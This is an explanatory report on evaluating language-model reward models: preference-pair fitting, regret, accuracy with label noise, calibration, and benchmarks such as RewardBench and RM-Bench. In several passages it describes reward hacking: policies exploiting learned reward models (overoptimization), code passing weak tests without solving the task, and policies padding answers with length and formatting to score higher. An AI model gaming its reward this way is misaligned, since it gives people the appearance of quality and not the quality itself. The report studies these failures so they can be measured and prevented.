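# Evaluating language-model reward models without a ground-truth reward

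## What a reward model is and what can stand in for the true reward

A reward model is a program that judges responses to a prompt, either by giving each one a numerical score or by picking the better of two. It is nearly always a language model. Developers need reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from a limited number of these choices, then scores millions of new responses. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model to write responses that score higher.

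A reward model should approximate the true reward, which is what people actually want from a response. The true reward is not recorded anywhere, so an evaluator cannot check a reward model's scores against it the way they could check predicted house prices against actual prices. Evaluation therefore has to be indirect, and how far to trust an indirect test depends on where the scores come from and what the evaluator uses in place of the true reward.

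### From preference pairs to scores

The standard pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model against that reward model. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

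One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a current source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label doesn't record whether the participant cared about the right name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

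To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

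Fitting means choosing the reward model's weights so as to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 when the label favors the first response and 1.31 when it favors the second. If 73 people in 100 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. A well-fitted model should therefore score two responses close together when people are divided between them, and far apart when most people prefer the same one.

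Only the difference enters the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to forget when reading scores. Add 5 to both answers about South Africa, making them 6.2 and 5.2, and the prediction is still 0.73. More generally, replace $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f$ is any function of the prompt alone. The $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison:

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

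No quantity of preference data can therefore determine $f$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the change leaves the best policy under the usual training objective untouched as well, since the policy collects $f(x)$ whatever it writes. (Tasks with many steps allow a wider family of harmless changes, known as potential shaping.)

The freedom in choosing $f$ does not harm training, but it can mislead an evaluator. A response that scores 6 on a cooking question is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a legal question, and a higher average on one set of prompts than on another may be due entirely to $f$. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, goes further and limits meaningful score differences to those between responses, or features of responses, that similar training comparisons connect. The labels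 do constrain the size of the gap between two responses to the same prompt, because doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the predicted probability of preferring the higher-scoring response from 0.73 to 0.88.

### Scalar models and judges

A scalar reward model returns a single number. Developers build one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that has one output. The network condenses the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and the new layer computes their weighted sum. If developers trained only the new layer, they would be fitting a logistic regression on differences between features, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, they train the full network.

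The alternative is a language model acting as a judge, also called a generative reward model. It reads the prompt and one or more responses, often with written criteria, then writes an assessment that ends in a grade or verdict. Some judges are general-purpose models given instructions, and others are trained further on preference data. A judge can reason about a response before grading it, but it has to generate text for every verdict. A judge that compares pairs can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible with scalar scores.

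Each additional comparison takes more compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA language model, has its judge compare every pair of responses to a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for sixteen responses. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead compares each response with one fixed reference and converts the result into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which gives each response a numerical score. A fixed reference sets the per-prompt constant by convention, but scores still can't be compared between prompts, because the reference may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next.

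### Selecting responses and training a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy.

Training the policy usually means maximizing the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

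The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s responses. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy would move away from such responses.

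Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO approach the maximum by repeatedly sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them, and adjusting the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that at the optimum the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the loss can train the policy directly.

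### Why there is no true reward to consult

Theoretical work writes the true reward as a function, $r^*$, and reasons about it as though it existed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that RLHF assumes an unknown reward that encodes at least some aspects of human preferences and that nobody can access directly. Developers often start with no more than a descriptive guideline, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), but they can collect people's choices.

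Even unlimited preference data might not determine a scalar reward, because there may be none that fits. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a scalar reward reproduces the preferences exactly if and only if their log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of responses. For example, if people prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, the log odds are about 1 each, so a scalar reward would require log odds of about 2 for A over C, or a probability of 0.88. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The paper shows that preferences generally violate this condition when raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

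People also disagree with one another, so defining "the true reward" partly means deciding whose wishes count. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust aggregate, and collecting more data doesn't settle that choice.

### Four stand-ins

Without the true reward, an evaluator has to rely on other judgments, which in practice come from human votes, automatic correctness checks, a judge model or a gold reward model.

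Human votes are the closest substitute for the true reward, and Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, though they note that it is expensive. But a vote also depends on how much attention the rater gave. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models raters as partly weighing the responses and partly falling back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default can itself be expressed as a score for each response, Bradley–Terry fits it perfectly and the reward model learns it as part of the reward. Suppose careful reading favours A by 0.5 and habit favours B by 0.8. The votes will then favour B, and the reward model will learn to favour B too. New votes from the same raters would seem to confirm this mistake, because the raters would still have the same habit.

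For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. An evaluator can then test, without a rater, whether the reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one. The check can still be wrong where its coverage is thin. For example, code may exploit weak test cases and pass without solving the problem. A larger limitation is that these checks measure only correctness, and leave out the helpfulness, safety, tone and style that Liu and colleagues name. A reward model that reliably spots a wrong integral may still be unable to judge a letter of condolence.

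Judge models fill much of that gap, because they can grade anything and cost far less than people. Studies that Liu and colleagues review suggest that training on AI feedback can match training on human feedback for summarization and dialogue. However, a judge's verdicts reflect its biases and overconfidence. If the reward model learned from the same judge, or a closely related one, agreement between them partly measures shared error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using one judge to supply training rewards and a different one to evaluate the finished policy. The second judge can reveal that a policy has learned the first judge's quirks, but not that it exploits a weakness both judges have. Both use a rubric of weighted criteria, with negative weights for things a response should avoid. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by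 the total positive weight. With criteria worth +5, +3 and −4, a response that meets the first and has the fault described in the last scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

In experiments, researchers can treat one reward model, called the gold reward model, as the true reward and have it label preference pairs. They fit a second reward model to those labels, select or train with the second, and score the results with the first. They can then measure the second model's error on any response at any point in training, which no panel of raters could do. In the best-known result from this design, due to Leo Gao and colleagues and redrawn in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the learned score keeps climbing as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the gold score rises and then falls. This pattern is known as overoptimization.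 The design leaves out human raters. A gold model acts like a single rater with perfectly consistent preferences, which a neural network can represent by construction, so learning from it is probably easier than learning from a crowd.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

Automatic checkers have taken over much of the work of reward models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that scalar reward models have done little for hard reasoning problems and that policies learn to exploit them, whereas verified rewards have worked well in mathematics and coding. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with such rewards, advises making tasks verifiable whenever possible and reserving learned rewards for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness.

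Recent models follow roughly that division. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards first, then a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers its successor, reports sending each sample to either a verifier or a reward model. NVIDIA also trained a specialist chat model, mainly by RLHF with a generative reward model, and distilled it into the final system along with specialists in other fields. The chat specialist accounted for 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to write together.

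Developers still use learned reward models, increasingly as judges, for the tasks that checkers can't score. This complicates evaluation because verifiable correctness, the least disputable stand-in for the true reward, is unavailable where developers depend on reward models most.

### Regret

The cost of a bad reward model has a standard definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of the responses that policy $\pi$ produces. If $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest $J$, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that results from optimizing the reward model, then

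$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for policies that select responses with an imperfect reward model. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides the loss by the difference between the best and worst achievable $J$, so that 0 means no loss and 1 means the worst possible outcome.

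A reward model can agree with more preferences than another and still have higher regret. For a prompt with only ten possible responses, a reward model might order nine of them correctly but give the worst one the top score. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%, but picking the highest-scoring response always returns the worst one, for a normalized regret of 1. A second reward model that ranks the best response first and the other nine in reverse order gets 9 pairs right, an accuracy of 20%, but its regret is 0.

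Real reward models are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why evaluators want to know regret, which they can only estimate without $r^*$. Skalse and colleagues see problems with both obvious approaches. Evaluating the reward model on a test set checks it only on the distribution the set came from, and optimization moves the policy off that distribution. Training a policy and judging the result is very expensive, and when the policy turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward model or the training caused the failure.

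## Measuring agreement with held-out preferences

The easiest way to test a reward model is to use preference pairs that its developers kept out of training. The evaluator measures preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Most mistakes come from choosing the pairs badly or misreading the result.

### The procedure

The evaluator should first split the data by prompt, so that all pairs sharing a prompt are in the same set, either training or test. Datasets often contain several pairs per prompt. If the data is split by pair instead, a reward model may be trained on pairs in which response A beats B and C, then tested on A against D, and choose correctly because it has memorized A. Near-duplicate prompts on both sides of the split cause the same leakage.

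Annotators may call two responses equally good, and evaluators usually drop such ties. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Dropping ties is reasonable because they have no right answer, but then a reward model isn't penalized for scoring equally good responses far apart. Scores can also tie, especially when a judge grades from 1 to 10. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. If tied scores get half credit instead, a judge that gives every response the same grade gets 50% rather than 0%. Applying the same rule to every model matters more than which rule is used.

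The reward model then scores both responses. A scalar model scores each one separately. A judge model that sees both in one prompt may favor whichever comes first, so Ma and colleagues shuffle the order. Shuffling stops this bias from systematically helping or hurting the chosen response, but the bias still causes errors. Judging each pair in both orders shows how many verdicts flip.

Accuracy over $n$ pairs is then

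$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

### Intervals and paired tests

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 70% on 1,000 pairs, the interval is plus or minus 2.8 points. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so the real interval is wider. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts with replacement many times, recomputes the accuracy each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

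Small test sets give very imprecise estimates of agreement. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with 71.5% and ChatGPT with 65.6% of labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each figure comes from 128 examples, so its margin of error is about 8 points.

Two reward models should be compared on the same pairs, because most pairs are easy or hard for both and don't help show which model is better. Suppose model A gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right and model B gets 720. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference is 2 points plus or minus 4. But suppose both models are right on 670 pairs and both wrong on 250, so that only A is right on 30 and only B on 50. McNemar's test uses only those 80 disagreements. If the models were equally good, the disagreements should split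 about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 50 to 30 would have a probability of about 0.03. With the same accuracies but 300 disagreements, split 160 to 140, the probability would be about 0.27, and the evaluator would have little reason to prefer B.

Even a paired test needs a lot of data to detect ordinary improvements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts, found that doubling the reward model's training data raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, the evaluator needs about 3,200 pairs just to reduce the margin of error to 1.1 points.

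### The ceiling set by noisy labels

A reward model can be right and still lose a point because the label is wrong. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the reward model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy $q$ matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

Even a perfect model measures only $1-e$. To estimate $e$, two annotators can label the same pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, which gives

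$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Labelers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time. That implies a labeler error rate $e$ of about 0.17, which limits measured accuracy to about 83%. A reward model that is truly 80% accurate would score about 70% against these labels.

Under these assumptions, a reward model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another, because it learns from many annotators and their individual errors partly average out. The annotators' agreement rate is therefore not a ceiling on the model's, though people often treat it as one.

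Noise also multiplies every real difference between models by $1-2e$, about 0.66 here, so a real gain of 3 points is measured as 2. Inverting the formula gives $q = (\text{measured} - e)/(1-2e)$, which turns a measured 70% plus or minus 2.8 into roughly 80% plus or minus 4.3. This correction is sensitive to the agreement rate. A measured 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 85% if annotators agree 66% of the time, and to 77% if they agree 77% of the time.

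Taking the majority of three labels would cut $e$ from 0.17 to about 0.075 and raise the ceiling to 92%. Results from the summarization project are roughly consistent with this. Where enough labels existed, using the most common of three raised labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, compared with the 78% expected if errors are independent and researchers err as often as labelers. For a test set, though, it is usually better to label new pairs than to add labels to existing ones. With 3,000 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points with one label per pair, and 1.6 with three labels on each of 1,000 pairs. The evaluator needs repeated labels only on a subset large enough to estimate $e$.

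The assumption of independent errors can fail badly. Annotators who share a habit like the one described earlier will agree on wrong labels, which makes the estimate of $e$ too low. A reward model that has learned the same habit may score above the supposed ceiling.

A single error rate also doesn't fit every pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that label noise depends on the example, with complex or ambiguous prompts producing more of it. They ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable labeling errors, on five datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. These figures shouldn't be used as $e$ in the formula, because a value of 0.39 would cap accuracy on HH-RLHF at 61%, yet the six models listed in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* all score between 65.6% and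 71.5%. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Pan and colleagues label each response separately, whereas a rejected response in HH-RLHF is only worse than one particular alternative.

Uneven noise also lowers the ceiling. Suppose everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and the other 56% are coin flips. Two annotators will again agree 72% of the time, but no reward model's expected accuracy can exceed 72%. An agreement rate of 72% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 72% to the familiar 83%, which is the most optimistic value. In the coin-flip case, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 70% is right on about 95% of the pairs that everyone agrees on.

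### When disagreement is taste

So far a minority label has counted as an error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the other common interpretation, in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of a population. If 60% of people prefer A, a label for B is an accurate report from one of the other 40%. The best possible accuracy on that pair is still 60%, but collecting more labels now gives a more precise estimate of that percentage instead of revealing a right answer.

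In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses. Excluding slight preferences, annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. In one example, the prompt was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The responses were 356 and 53 words long, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, but the gap between verbosity and error is large enough that I would not expect relabeling to reverse it.

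Some disagreement can be reduced. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, and traces both to the data, the task and the annotators. Poor task design is the easiest of these sources to fix. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, the rate at which annotators did not contradict one another rose from 0.63 to 0.75. In the summarization project, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed, though discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes. Asking the same annotator again after a few weeks also helps distinguish mistakes from preferences, since mistaken answers should change more often.

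Where tastes differ, evaluators can report accuracy separately for contested and uncontested pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly separates objective from subjective preferences in its human-labeled data. A reward model that receives only the prompt and response cannot satisfy two users who want different things. Ma and colleagues built pairs in which both responses are good in general but only one fits a particular user's stated criteria. Without access to user profiles, the best model reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between personal criteria and what most people like.

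### Published agreement rates and accuracies

Percentage agreement between annotators on two-way choices tends to be in the low to mid 70s. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% for the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Rates from other formats must be converted before they can be compared with these. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but they were choosing among four responses, where chance agreement is 25%. Zhang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

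Reward models score slightly below these agreement rates. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested reached 66.6% accuracy, and the best ensemble of judges reached 68.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 64% to 68% for standard reward models against every annotator's label. Accuracy near 70% on individual human votes is therefore normal, and 90% would suggest easy pairs, filtered labels or leakage.

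### Log loss, Brier score and calibration

Accuracy treats a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 alike. Other measures first convert each gap into a Bradley–Terry probability, then compare it with the label. Log loss is the training loss computed on held-out pairs. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, coded as 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - z_i)^2$$

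Two reward models can favor the same response in every pair and both be right 73% of the time, even though one always predicts a 0.73 probability that its favored response is preferred and the other always predicts 0.99.

| Prediction for the favored response | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 73% | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 (no preference) | – | 0.69 | 0.25 |

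The overconfident model scores worse on both measures than a model with no preference. Log loss puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error, so a few bad labels can dominate the total, while each pair adds at most 1 to the Brier sum.

As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because individual outcomes remain uncertain. With several votes per pair, evaluators can replace the 0 or 1 label with the fraction of annotators who chose each response, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does. Predicting 0.6 for a 60–40 split then earns a perfect Brier score of zero, while accuracy measures only whether the model sides with the majority.

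A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts 0.8, people choose the favored response 80% of the time. Nobody knows the true probability for each pair, so *RewardUQ* (2026) and others estimate calibration by grouping similar predictions into bins. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\big|$$

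Suppose a model predicts 0.90 on average for 300 pairs and gets 75% right, and predicts 0.65 on average for 700 pairs and gets 68% right. Its calibration error is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.066. The separate errors, 0.15 and 0.03, are more useful than the total because they show that the model is overconfident when the reward gap is large. A model that predicts its average accuracy for every pair has zero calibration error, so calibration error should be reported with accuracy and never replace it.

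Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that safety filtering and other uses that need a probability for a single response require a further calibration step. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes calibration but not accuracy or any best-of-N choice. It does affect training with a KL penalty, where doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

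### Ranking several responses

With more than two responses per prompt, evaluators can test a whole ranking. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 70% accuracy gives a tau of 0.4. Spearman's correlation compares rank positions and penalizes large displacements more. Best-of-N depends more directly on how often the best response gets the highest score. In the earlier example, where the worst of ten responses is ranked first, tau is 0.6 even though the top choice is always wrong.

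If a checker labels each response correct or incorrect, the area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. Frick and colleagues rescale scores within each prompt before pooling them, which removes the arbitrary per-prompt constant. Their Spearman and Kendall figures instead measure how well a reward model ranks 20 language models after averaging over many prompts. The reward model with 66.6% accuracy on individual pairs reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.93 there, because averaging cancels most of its errors.

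Calibration also applies to rankings. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still misstate the chance that a given response is best. In one of their examples, three items are equally good and the model correctly gives every pairwise comparison a probability of one half, but it gives two of the items a 5/12 chance of being first and the third 1/6, when each should have 1/3. They also tested reward models on prompts with four responses, converting scores to the probability of being best with $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The link was weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following, perhaps because a small mistake there can ruin an otherwise good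 answer.

### Whose responses to compare

On-policy pairs come from the policy that the reward model will select from or train, and off-policy pairs come from other models or people. Off-policy pairs are simple to reuse, and many already have labels, but they can be too easy to judge. If one language model wins 70% of its comparisons, a reward model can reach 70% accuracy on them by favoring that model's style, which doesn't help it choose between two responses from the same policy. Frick and colleagues therefore draw 32 responses per prompt from a single model for their correctness tests.

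On-policy pairs match the intended use, but they need new labels whenever the policy changes, and the labels are noisier because the responses are more alike. The summarization project measured agreement on pairs from three policies, and both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. The margins are standard errors, and the reward model is the project's larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters.

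| Policy that wrote the summaries | Two labelers agree | Reward model agrees with a labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B, trained on human feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

The reward model appears to be 7 points less accurate on the policy trained with human feedback. But labelers also agree with each other less on that policy's outputs, and correcting for noise with the earlier formula gives true accuracies of about 81% and 77% for the two larger policies. Most of the drop could therefore be label noise. The labelers' agreement rate is too uncertain to settle this, because changing it by one standard error in either direction puts the corrected 77% anywhere from about 72% to 91%. An on-policy test needs enough repeated labels to narrow that range.

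### What accuracy discards

Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in the size of their score gaps, which affects how much a policy learns from them. They can also differ in how well small gaps identify the pairs that divide annotators, which Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref. Gap size in a standard Bradley–Terry model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.46, slightly worse than chance (0.5). A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.62. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, at 66.3% and 66.4%.

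Accuracy also hides systematic errors. In the summarization project, people edited summaries to improve them, and the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the human evaluators' rate of 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for humans. A policy trained on that reward model therefore has an incentive to write longer summaries.

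Errors near the top of the score range matter most, because selection and training both favor high-scoring responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated overall, but became less accurate as the test was restricted to pairs in which both responses scored above a rising threshold. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. An evaluator can repeat this check on any test set with enough pairs. Because raw scores aren't comparable between prompts, setting the threshold within each prompt is safer, for instance by testing only pairs from the top quarter of the policy's responses.

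## Choosing and reading a benchmark suite

A benchmark suite is a published set of prompts and responses, with labels showing which response is better. An evaluator who uses one doesn't have to collect preference pairs and can compare a reward model with others on the same items. The drawback is that someone else chose the prompts, responses, labels and weights, and those choices largely determine what a score means.

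### RewardBench and the parts of a suite

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used suite, and most later suites use its format or were designed to fix its weaknesses. Its prompts come mostly from existing tests of language models, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. The measure is preference accuracy, so guessing earns 50%.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen against rejected |
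|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Usually a strong model's answer against a weak model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly a correct answer against a polished one that misses the question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a useful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against incorrect code or mathematics |

Most of these labels follow from how the pairs were made. For example, if one response is working code and the other is code with a bug, nobody has to vote on which is better. Labeling pairs this way avoids much of the noise in individual human votes, but it limits the suite to differences that someone can verify.

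The benchmark's final score is a weighted average of its four sections and a group of older preference datasets, which has half the weight of a section. Within a section, every pair counts equally, except in Reasoning, where code and mathematics each make up half the score even though code has more than twice as many pairs. One Chat pair therefore affects the final score about 5.5 times as much as one code pair. ArmoRM, the top model in the paper, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older datasets, for a total of 89.0. Without the older datasets, its total would be 90.8.

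The averaging method can change which model scores higher. JudgeBench is a suite of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* weights these four categories equally and reports 83.4 for its best reward model, behind 86.2 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at high effort. JudgeBench's official rule weights every pair equally. Zhilin Wang (2025) used that rule in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* and measured 82 for the Skywork model, ahead of the 80.9 listed for o3-mini.

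### Crossing errors with style

When a strong model wrote one response and a weak model wrote the other, a reward model can often pick the better one by style alone. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) largely removed this cue by using GPT-4o to write both responses for about 79% of the prompts. The remaining prompts are harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. For chat questions, they used a long prompt full of examples to make GPT-4o add a factual error, and annotators confirmed the error. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right one and a wrong one.

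They then wrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Each chosen version is compared with each rejected version, so each of the 1,327 prompts yields nine comparisons. The chosen response has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the rejected response has the more elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

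One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", but 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence, ranking it above the correct one. On Hard comparisons overall, one of the leading reward models of the time reached only 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

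The average over all nine comparisons doesn't show this weakness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists almost the same RM-Bench average for InternLM2-20B-Reward (72.1%) and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (72.2%), but on Hard comparisons InternLM2 gets 62.8% and Nemotron gets 47.8%. I would choose InternLM2 for training a policy, because a policy can easily learn to write longer answers with more formatting.

A developer can also trade accuracy on one kind of comparison for accuracy on another. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the average barely changed. Because they had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, it was no longer an independent test. They checked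 the new model on a different suite, RewardBench 2, where its score fell by 1.4 points.

### One good response against several bad ones

In best-of-N selection, a reward model must find the best of many responses, which is harder than picking the better of two. Two suites from 2024 test this task directly.

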